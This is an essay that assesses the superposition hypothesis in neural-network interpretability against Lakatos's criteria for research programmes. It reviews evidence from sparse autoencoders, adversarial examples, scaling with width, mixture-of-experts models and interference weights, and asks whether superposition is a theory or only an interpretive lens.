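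Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a different revision, in which some latents are arbitrary but the subspace they span is not. This makes a clear prediction, which their experiments largely confirm. The revision also explains why the feature count varies where the latents are unstable, but it does not determine the count there, because a plane can hold two features, twenty, or a single continuous one.

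### The five appraisal questions

Both revisions make predictions that researchers have been able to check, so they are more than excuses. But neither supports superposition in particular. Nesting should reduce absorption whether or not features overlap, and shared subspaces are equally compatible with a theory in which there is no definite number of features.

| Question | Nesting the dictionaries | Treating some subspaces as the stable units |
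|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction and assumption | The number of latents settles at the number of features; the revision blames identifiability, and training in particular | The same prediction; the revision blames the identifiability of single directions, and possibly one-dimensionality |
| Revision, and whether available beforehand | Each level must reconstruct the activation alone; no, researchers devised it in response to splitting and absorption | Dictionaries agree on a region but divide it differently; partly, since work on circles had already shown that SAEs can cut up one feature arbitrarily |
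| New prediction | Less absorption, and more agreement between seeds and widths | Unstable latents span similar subspaces in every run |
| Test and result | Absorption fell and agreement between seeds rose in related designs, but recovery of known features stayed poor; convergence across widths remains to be shown | Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed it in artificial data and found good support in GPT-2, where the subspaces are large enough to overlap considerably anyway |
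| Same prediction from a rival | Yes; absorption occurs without superposition, so reducing it does not depend on superposition either | Yes; a theory on which activations have no definite number of features also predicts it |

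## Whether superposition has predicted anything new

The superposition programme has made claims about much more than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier and how a model's error depends on its width. On Lakatos's original account, a confirmed prediction is novel if nobody knew the fact or had reason to expect it. On Zahar's account, a known fact also counts if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it.

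### What the hypothesis was built to explain

Polysemantic neurons fail both tests. Researchers proposed superposition to explain them, and they can also arise from rotated features, as described earlier, or by chance. Victor Lecomte and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own, an effect they call incidental polysemanticity. The random initial weights sometimes favour the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthens this overlap.

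Suppose that 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one even though at least 900 neurons remain free. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much chance overlap and a shortage of neurons each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

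The toy experiment of 2022 was a more serious test. Elhage and colleagues wrote that one could dismiss superposition if networks could not represent more features than they have neurons, and they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration that networks could. Compressed sensing made the result plausible but did not guarantee that training would find such a representation. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a different toy model and found good agreement on three qualitative aspects of the phase diagram, which shows when a network drops a feature, stores it in a shared dimension or gives it its own. This is a confirmed novel prediction, but only about small networks trained on artificial data.

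### Interpretable directions

Elhage and colleagues also proposed using sparse coding to find feature directions in ordinary networks. This implied that people would find a learned dictionary easier to interpret than individual neurons. A year later, Bricken and colleagues found that people rated their sparse autoencoder's latents as much easier to interpret than the neurons.

Researchers had some reason to expect this. Shi and colleagues describe 2018 work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which found that the embedding of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for those meanings. Arora's team recovered the vectors by sparse coding. The result also doesn't require features to overlap. If a network's features were at right angles to each other but not aligned with its neurons, a sparse dictionary could still find them, and they would be easier to interpret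 than the neurons. To point to superposition, a dictionary would have to find more separate features than there are dimensions.

Interpretability is weak evidence. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most strongly activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron (Shi and colleagues also review this study). Dictionaries of random directions also do well on some standard tests.

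Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived a more specific prediction. Suppose two networks represent the same n features in m dimensions, with unrelated random arrangements of arrows. Two standard measures of similarity then give a score of about

m / (m + n)

Networks that represent exactly the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions get a similarity score of only about 0.09. If superposition causes such low scores, the scores should rise once sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have separated each network's features.

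This happened in simulations with known features, and for most of the pairs of image models that Liu and colleagues tested. However, the image-model test was biased towards the latents. It measured how well one network's latents, or its raw activations, predicted the other network's activations. The team had trained the two networks' SAEs jointly, so each network's latents had already been trained to reconstruct the other's activations, and they used twice as many latents as dimensions. Both choices could raise the latents' scores even without superposition. The idea was also not new in 2026. Liu and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2025 paper by André Longon and colleagues, with showing that separating superposed features can reveal similarity that raw activations hide.

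### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, though a person would still classify it correctly. Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference makes such attacks easier. An attacker can change the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others whose arrows overlap with its own, choosing the changes so that their effects add up.

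A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose n arrows of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, and ignore the ReLU. The best attack of size ε changes a feature's reading by

ε√(n/m)

The squared error is therefore n/m times as large as it would be without overlap, or five times as large for 100 features in 20 dimensions. In the 2022 toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

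The same paper listed further consequences. Attacks designed for one network should often work on another, and networks that resist attacks should perform worse and be easier to interpret. Researchers had observed all of this by 2019, so none of these predictions was novel on the original account. They have a better claim to novelty on Zahar's account, because nobody devised superposition to explain adversarial examples. But rival theories explain many of the same observations. In 2019, for example, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. Elhage and colleagues called such theories "compelling" and hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice.

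Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, vulnerability to adversarial attacks and the number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99. Training the models to resist attacks also reduced superposition. Elhage and colleagues had briefly reported this effect in 2022, though they had to train against attacks 80 per cent as large as the input to remove superposition completely. Vulnerability did not depend only on the amount of superposition. It dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the models trained against attacks were often more robust than their level of superposition suggested.

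Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody can count its features directly, so they used an SAE's reconstruction error as a substitute. The error was lower for versions of the network trained to resist larger attacks, which they took to mean less superposition. In a footnote they argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting something surprising, even if someone later finds another explanation. Lakatos would have had some sympathy with this. But the prediction was about superposition, and reconstruction error can also depend on several other things. For example, a network trained against attacks may ignore fine detail in images, which could make its activations easier to reconstruct without changing how much its features overlap.

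Another substitute for measuring overlap gives a different result. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 study by Leonard Bereska and colleagues, who calculated an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an SAE's latents. Ten equally active latents count as ten features, but they count as fewer if a few of them dominate. Training against attacks increased this number on simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity, and reduced it on complex tasks or in networks with little capacity. Neither team measured overlap itself, so it is unclear whether such training reduces superposition in ordinary networks.

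In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues avoided SAEs by studying the last step of a classifier, where the weights give each class a known direction. In their toy task, a network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

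The team derived the best attack from the class directions and found that actual attacks closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is less impressive than it sounds. The network's scores are a linear function of its input, and the attack method follows their slope, so it should find roughly this direction with or without overlap. Three controls are more informative:

- When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it placed the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.
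- When the number of dimensions stayed fixed, adding classes steadily made the network easier to fool.
- When one class had to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left its inputs unchanged.

These results are good evidence that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in this setting. The researchers also varied which inputs occurred together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks on one worked on another. With strongly patterned inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that transfer depends on which inputs occur together, and this is one of the programme's better predictions about adversarial examples. The prediction is not unique to superposition, though, because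 other researchers had already linked transfer to similarity between networks' representations.

The evidence from more realistic image classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues made a ten-class classifier compress its final activations into two dimensions. The overlap between class directions then predicted how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the number of dimensions changed. Overlap in the final layer therefore cannot be the main reason these classifiers are easy to fool. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition can cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary for it.

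### Loss and width

Researchers have known for years that the loss of language models (the error that training tries to reduce) falls roughly as a power law as the models get larger. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation. If a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, the arrows that represent them may be spread out almost as if at random. The squared overlaps between one random arrow and the m axes add up to 1, so the average squared overlap is 1/m. If interference causes most of the loss, the loss should also be proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width m should halve it.

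The paper contrasts this with weak superposition, in which the network leaves out many features and most of the loss comes from them. How the loss changes with width then depends on how common the missing features are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.1, for example, doubling the width removes only about 7 per cent of the loss. The predictions for the two regimes therefore differ clearly when frequencies fall off slowly.

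Shi and colleagues report the paper's fitted exponent for openly available language models as 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the width-dependent part of the loss to about 53 per cent of its previous value. This is close to the predicted 50 per cent, although the exponent differs from 1 by more than the stated uncertainty. Token frequencies fell off with an exponent near 1, which is in the range where the theory predicts 1/m scaling.

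The fit treats each token as a feature and measures overlap only at the language-model head, the final step that scores every possible next token. Overlap there is unavoidable in models such as Llama 3 8B, which has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions. The result therefore does not show that earlier layers are in superposition, or that interference in those layers determines the loss.

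A rival explanation can also predict the exponent. In 2021 Yasaman Bahri and colleagues argued that, for a sufficiently wide network, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to one over the width, simply because a well-behaved limit exists. Their argument does not require features to overlap.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found a more distinctive pattern in toy models. In one set of experiments there were 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks ignored some features entirely, and their loss fell slowly with width. Above a critical width, networks represented every feature and the loss fell roughly as 1/m. If n is the number of features and E the average number active at once, the critical width grows roughly in proportion to

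E log(n/E)

Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 should raise the critical width by a factor of about 1.7. Guo and colleagues did not test language models, but a bend in a language model's loss curve that moved this way would be better evidence for superposition than an exponent close to 1.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues argued that such models should have less superposition. An ordinary network computes every neuron for every token, even though most features are absent, so having features share neurons saves a lot of computation. If a network could skip inactive neurons, it could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones. This would avoid interference between the features without adding computation.

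They made this prediction in 2022 without testing it, and it did not concern a known fact, so it is the programme's best candidate for novelty on the original account. In the same passage, they suggested that superposition might explain why mixture-of-experts models had not proved more effective. Mixture-of-experts has since become the dominant design for scaling language models, so the shortfall they were trying to explain did not last.

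Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no direct test of the prediction. Two earlier studies come close. The first, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025), extended the 2022 toy model. It used 100 features and compared an ordinary network that had 20 dimensions with networks that divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose.

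The size of this effect is uncertain because the formula for features per dimension is ambiguous. It weights each expert by how much the network uses it, then divides by k, the number of experts active at once. The paper describes the weight both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average share of the output. Dividing by k is correct for the probability, but understates superposition by a factor of k for the share. The ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison with four experts, because only one was active at a time. The ordinary network also reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore confirmed that experts reduce superposition in these toy models, but not that they do so without making reconstruction less accurate.

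In the second study, *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 trained language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept using between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron does almost as well as many, the model probably has a neuron devoted to that concept. Single-neuron classifiers did much better in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones, and the advantage was larger in models that activated a smaller share of their experts. A mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters outperformed an ordinary model from the same family with seven times as many.

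This result is in the predicted direction, but the method may exaggerate its size. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and kept the best score, so mixture-of-experts models had many more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and measured performance with the F1 score. A classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.97 if 95 per cent of the tokens contain the concept, but 0.67 if half do. Unless the researchers rebalanced the examples after routing, part of the advantage could come from the router.

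The study also measured neurons instead of overlap between features, and neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Scores for polysemanticity can also mislead. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to a set of words with several meanings. In about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic, the two inputs shared a word form but did not involve different concepts. Herbst and colleagues used a different test, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about inferring from a neuron's responses how many concepts it represents.

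A rival theory could also explain why expert neurons have fewer meanings. A neuron that receives only legal text has fewer unrelated properties to respond to, whether or not features compete for space. A more direct test would be to train both kinds of model on the same text and compare how much the directions for a fixed list of concepts overlap.

### Interference weights

If features overlap, the connections between them should be affected too. Researchers can calculate how strongly a feature in one layer influences a feature in another. Part of that influence may exist only because the two features' directions overlap with those of other features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights.

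Researchers reinterpreted the 2022 toy model as a network that should copy each feature to its own output without affecting the other outputs. But in the pentagon arrangement, each feature has a weight of about 0.31 on its neighbours' outputs, purely because the features overlap. When the researchers trained two networks from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared two language models.

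This is a natural extension of the original programme. The 2022 paper had already suggested that a network imitates a larger one, whose connections would also have to fit into the smaller network. The note says the team had worried about interference weights since before that paper appeared. The extension is therefore not ad hoc₃, but its match with the 2023 pattern isn't a novel prediction, because the researchers chose the toy model to reproduce that pattern and stopped training early to get a closer resemblance.

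The theory makes a testable prediction that removing interference weights from a language model should not harm its performance, and might improve it. Checking every connection is impractical, since two layers of 10 million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly, who describe their results as very preliminary, suggest that researchers could check a small sample instead.

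### The record so far

The programme's clearest successes come from toy models, where researchers know the features and can measure overlap. In trained networks, tests usually use a substitute for overlap or examine a layer where overlap is unavoidable. The programme has mostly explained facts that were already known, and the mixture-of-experts prediction is the most promising exception.

| Prediction | First stated | Main tests | Outcome where features are known | Outcome in trained networks | Novel? |
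|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons are polysemantic | 2020 | Inspection of neurons | Confirmed | Already known | No, on either account |
| Networks can store more features than they have dimensions | 2020 | Elhage and colleagues | Confirmed | Not settled | Yes, for toy models |
| Sparse dictionaries find interpretable directions | 2022 | Bricken and colleagues | SAEs recover features when their assumptions hold | Confirmed, but overlap is not required | Weakly, on the original account; no on Zahar's |
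| Overlap makes networks easier to attack | 2022 | Elhage and colleagues; Gorton and Lewis; Stevinson and colleagues | Confirmed as a sufficient cause | Suggestive; not shown to be the main cause | No for the known facts; partly for how transfer depends on the data |
| Training against attacks reduces superposition | 2022 | Elhage and colleagues; Gorton and Lewis; Bereska and colleagues | Confirmed | Substitute measures disagree | Yes, for toy models |
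| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | 2022 | Chaudhari and colleagues; Herbst and colleagues | Confirmed, with higher loss | Neurons appear less polysemantic; overlap not measured | Yes on the original account; doubtful on Zahar's |
| Loss falls as one over width | 2025 | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*; Guo and colleagues | Confirmed above a critical width | Exponent of 0.91, with overlap examined only at the head | Partly; a rival also predicts an exponent of 1 |
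| Interference weights differ between training runs | 2025 | The 2025 note | Confirmed | Fits a pattern seen in 2023 | No |
| Networks look more alike in SAE latents than in raw activations | By 2025 | Liu and colleagues | Confirmed | Mostly confirmed, in a test that favours latents | Doubtful, since earlier work had reported a similar effect |

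## Theory or interpretive lens

The clearest successes of superposition come from toy models, but researchers mostly use the idea to study language models, where it may serve as an interpretive lens rather than a theory. A theory rules out some observations, and its proponents can say which ones. An interpretive lens is a way of describing things that people use for as long as it helps them, and they don't treat any observation as refuting it.

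The description of a sound recording as a sum of pure tones is an interpretive lens. No recording could refute it, because the mathematics guarantees that some sum will match. Engineers use it because it makes certain kinds of noise easy to remove. The claim that a particular piano string vibrates 440 times a second is a small theory, since a measurement of 430 would refute it. A very wide SAE is like the sum of tones. With enough latents it can reconstruct any activations, so a good reconstruction does not by itself support superposition.

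Superposition could also be a theory of toy models that researchers use as a lens on large ones. It rules out some results in toy models. In the 2022 experiment, for example, a sixth feature in the five-dimensional network without a ReLU would have refuted it. *Case Study*, an unsigned assessment of the hypothesis, rates it as validated in toy models but somewhere between "proposed" and "causally suggestive" in real ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) compares the toy model to a model organism, a simple species that biologists study because it is easy to experiment on, and calls the assumption of linear features at best a useful approximation.

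### The argument that superposition is a lens

The case for the lens reading has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Researchers met every anomaly by changing an auxiliary assumption.
2. They widened the meaning of "feature" when an observation did not fit it.
3. They have never agreed on an observation that would refute the hard core.
4. So nobody is testing the hard core, and superposition works as a lens.

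The first premise is close to true. Researchers blamed dense latents on the sparsity assumption or on training, and circular features on the assumption that features are one-dimensional. They blamed persistent error on narrow dictionaries or on the SAE, and unstable feature counts on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose came closest to an exception because they treated latents as arbitrary divisions of the space, which casts doubt on whether there is a definite number of features.

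Lakatos thought it legitimate to protect a programme's hard core from failed predictions, and physicists did so with Newton's laws for more than two centuries. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, give the practical reason that holding the core fixed lets researchers direct a failed prediction at the other assumptions and learn something about those. They add that researchers should give up the core when protecting it becomes so cumbersome that it no longer helps them work. Researchers in almost any programme can protect a core on these terms. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) applies the same criteria to superdeterminism, a controversial approach to quantum physics that critics have called unscientific. Protecting a core therefore doesn't count for or against the superposition programme.

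The second premise is more convincing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) examines the closely related claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak version of this claim says only that some features are linear, so a defender can treat any nonlinear feature as an exception. In the survey's classification of the literature, 38 papers use the linear hypothesis to justify a method, six report counterexamples and two test it statistically.

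Olah's 2024 definition was broadened to allow multidimensional features, but evidence could still contradict it because it ruled out representations that do not add and scale. To make claims testable more generally, Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data and the acceptable error. They also ask researchers to state whether the model uses the feature, because a classifier can read information that has no effect on the output.

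For superposition, this would mean fixing a list of features in advance and choosing a standard for reading them. The standard strongly affects how much superposition a researcher can find. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the researcher reads each one as a weighted sum of the layer's d activation values. The shares of variance that these readings explain cannot add up to more than d, however long the list is. If the standard is 90 per cent of the variance for each feature, at most 853 features can pass in a layer of 768 dimensions, so the researcher could never find more than slight superposition.

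A standard that lets the researcher pick the highest score has no such limit. For instance, the seven days on a circle fail the first standard but pass this one. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same layer is in superposition. Each would still be testing a definite claim, provided they chose their standard before examining the layer.

One objection to the third premise is that some observations would at least count heavily against the core. *Case Study* describes an experiment that nobody seems to have done systematically in a language model. Researchers would push the activation along one SAE latent's direction with increasing strength and measure the effects on other features. If interference works as it does in toy models, the unwanted effects should grow with the overlap between the directions. *Case Study* warns that later layers might correct the interference,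 so a negative result would not be decisive, but Duhem's problem makes this true of every theory.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Newton's programme satisfied the first and, on Lakatos's account, the third, but Newtonian mechanics is still a theory, because it successfully predicted things such as the position of Neptune. The lens argument therefore gives no reason to change the answer already reached from the record of predictions.

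Researchers' own practice also counts against treating superposition purely as an interpretive lens. Barez and colleagues regard superposition as a consequence of what a network's architecture permits, and discuss designing architectures whose features are easier to access. That makes sense only if superposition is a property that networks can have to different degrees, and not just a way of describing them.

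### What researchers say about its status

People who work with superposition often admit how little they know. Templeton and colleagues call it a "pragmatically useful theory" that "still isn't that tested". Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". If it is merely useful, they say, researchers may find a better way than SAEs to divide a network into parts.

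In a note that Anthropic published in April 2024, Tom Henighan compared superposition to the caloric theory of heat. According to that theory, heat is a substance that repels itself, which is why it spreads from a hot object into a cold one. No such substance exists, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to develop an analysis of steam engines that physicists still rely on. Henighan thought superposition might well turn out to be false too, but that using it could still lead to lasting results. This view treats superposition as a theory, although it is easy to confuse with the lens reading. Caloric theory made claims about the world that were wrong, and anyone who expects experiments to disprove superposition assumes that it also makes claims about the world.

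Lewis Smith criticised a different claim, which Smith called the strong feature hypothesis. Lee and colleagues credit Smith with separating the weak linear hypothesis from the strong one, which holds that all features are directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would describe everything a network computes.

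This could fail in a chess program that picks its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations. The program reliably plays the stronger move, but no direction in its activations has to represent why that move is stronger. The opposite failure could occur in a program that repeats a step ten times. It may keep a count of the repetitions, which could be perfectly linear and yet correspond to nothing in the input. Smith found superposition itself much less contentious, so the criticism applies to the hope of listing every feature and not to the programme's hard core.

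In *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, Tan (2024) was confident that superposition is essentially correct but thought the evidence too weak to exclude the alternatives. For instance, SAEs might work by sorting inputs into clusters. If animals differed only in leg length and tail length, and a model read about just three species, an SAE could learn one easily interpreted latent for each species without finding either length. Tan also complained that the linear hypothesis mostly explains results after the fact and seldom predicts what will be linear.

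The most deflationary view appeared in an online discussion. After one participant said there was strong evidence that meaningful features exist in superposition, another replied that anyone would have predicted, without looking inside a model, that neurons do more than one thing and that a layer represents more things than it has dimensions. On this view, superposition is close to a reasonable default assumption, and the bold hypothesis was the older one that each neuron has a single meaning.

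The first participant largely agreed. Their evidence was that SAEs find more interpretable directions than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. They had expected the opposite. But this result is evidence that useful features are sparse, and provides little evidence about whether they overlap.

If the sceptic is right, the hard core is probably true, but confirming it would count for little as a novel result. More specific claims about how features overlap would still be surprising, but the sceptic knew of no strong evidence for any of them in large models.

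### A programme that defends its untested core

Doerig and colleagues, for example, openly defend the untested core of their research programme, which they call neuroconnectionism. The programme uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain, and its core claim is that such models are the best way to understand how brains compute. Critics object that the networks need far more labelled examples than people do, and that tiny changes to an image fool them. The team calls these failures "signposts, not roadblocks", and replies that they count against particular models and show researchers what to improve.

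The team can support its reply with results. Researchers used networks to design images that made chosen neurons in living brains fire more strongly than natural images did. Bao and colleagues used a network to derive a map of object properties. The map accounted for the responses of cells in a part of the macaque visual system where nobody had been able to identify what the cells preferred.

These predictions are about brains, which the programme is meant to explain. The equivalent for superposition would be surprising predictions about trained language models, and it has produced few of them. Superposition is stronger in another respect, because a single experiment could refute the claim that a layer holds a fixed list of features in superposition, whereas none could refute a claim about the best way to understand brains.

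Doerig and colleagues belong to the programme they are judging, and they do not explain how anyone would recognise a roadblock before it had caused years of failure. They also report that, by one measure, agreement between networks and the visual system has been falling in recent years, which a less sympathetic reader could treat as a sign of degeneration.

### Looking for a rival

Lakatos's criteria are comparative, so it matters whether superposition has a competitor. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) approached the question through the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists work within a shared paradigm until unsolved anomalies build up into a crisis. In Sharkey's account, a first wave of interpretability research studied individual neurons and had difficulty with polysemanticity. A second wave began with the toy models of 2022 and by 2025 was also in crisis.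 Its unsolved anomalies included the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature" and mixed results from practical uses of SAEs.

One such result came from a Google DeepMind team in March 2025. As elsiejang1 recounts in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, the team tested whether SAE latents helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Simpler methods did better, and the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. People drop an interpretive lens in the same way, when they find it less useful than the alternatives. The experiment measured usefulness, and its result did not challenge the programme's hard core.

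A crisis in Kuhn's sense concerns researchers' confidence, and researchers can lose confidence in a true theory. Lakatos would ask what a replacement predicts. Sharkey suggested parameter decomposition, which he and his colleagues were developing. It divides up a network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, instead of its activations. In the simplest case, one matrix of weights becomes a sum of components:

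W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to the part of the incoming activation that lies along its v and adds a multiple of its u to the output. If the activation is at right angles to v₂, the second component contributes nothing and can be deleted without changing the output for that input. The component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should be removable in this way whenever the text does not require that fact. The method searches for components that add up to the original weights, keeping each one as simple as possible and minimizing how many matter for any one input. A feature is then any property of the input that activates a component.

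Sharkey regarded this as a change in foundations, because it makes mechanisms basic and features secondary. But it doesn't contradict the hard core. The directions v₁, v₂, … can outnumber the dimensions and overlap, in which case an input intended for one component will slightly activate others. Because the components must add up to the real weights, their number is more constrained than that of SAE latents. A square matrix for a 768-dimensional layer has 589,824 entries, so at most that many components can be linearly independent. This limit is far above 768, so it still leaves plenty of room for superposition.

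Adam Shai, commenting on the proposal, replaced "parameter" with "activation" in its central passage to show how little the argument depended on the difference. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition keeps most of the second wave's ideas and is meant to solve its anomalies. On Zahar's account of novelty, solving those anomalies would therefore not count as a novel prediction. In June 2025, the methods were also not yet scalable or robust enough for anyone to show that they solved the anomalies in practice.

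Weekdays offer one good test of the approach. Sharkey expects the arrangement of features to reflect the mechanisms that act on them, so a model that arranges weekdays in a circle should have a mechanism that uses the circle. There is evidence that Llama does calendar arithmetic another way, which makes this a difficult case for the approach.

Accounts that start from manifolds also keep the main claim of superposition, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues found it quite plausible that features are higher-dimensional manifolds in superposition, which changes the shape of a feature but not that claim. A real rival would have to deny the claim. It could hold that a layer stores no more independent variables than it has dimensions, and that more specific concepts, such as particular people, are combinations of those variables. Tan lists a version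 of this among the alternative explanations of polysemantic neurons, but only in outline.

| Account | Basic unit | Relation to the hard core | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | A component of the weights | Compatible | Components stay the same between training runs where SAE latents change |
| Manifolds first | A curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional shape | Compatible, and proponents usually keep it | Intermediate values fill the gaps, and the network calculates with them |
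| Combinations without crowding | A variable that does not share its dimension | Rejects it | Every concept the network uses reduces to no more variables than the layer has dimensions |

Superposition faces little competition until someone develops the third account, so its survival so far is weaker evidence for it than it would otherwise be.

### Whether four years is long enough

The programme dates from 2022, but Sharkey traces the idea that neural systems might represent things this way to neuroscience work from about 1997. The literature has grown very recently. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and 596 of them appeared in 2024 and 2025.

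The history of brain models is a reason for patience. Doerig and colleagues describe HMAX, an early model of vision that matched some properties of cells in the visual cortex but failed to match their broader patterns of activity and could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Support for the approach dwindled, then recovered when researchers trained much larger networks on large collections of photographs and found that the networks' layers matched activity along the visual pathway. Abandoning the approach after HMAX would have been the kind of mistake Feyerabend warned about.

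Experiments on artificial networks are far quicker than experiments on brains because researchers can read and change every activation, so four years of this work should yield more evidence than four years of neuroscience. But the evidence also goes out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that the universe stays the same while physicists test a hypothesis, whereas interpretability researchers face new models with new activation spaces, and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

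Four years is long enough to judge particular revisions, many of which researchers have already tested, but it is a short time in which to judge the hard core. The programme is recent, but that does not excuse every gap, such as the lack of a direct test of the 2022 prediction about mixture-of-experts models.
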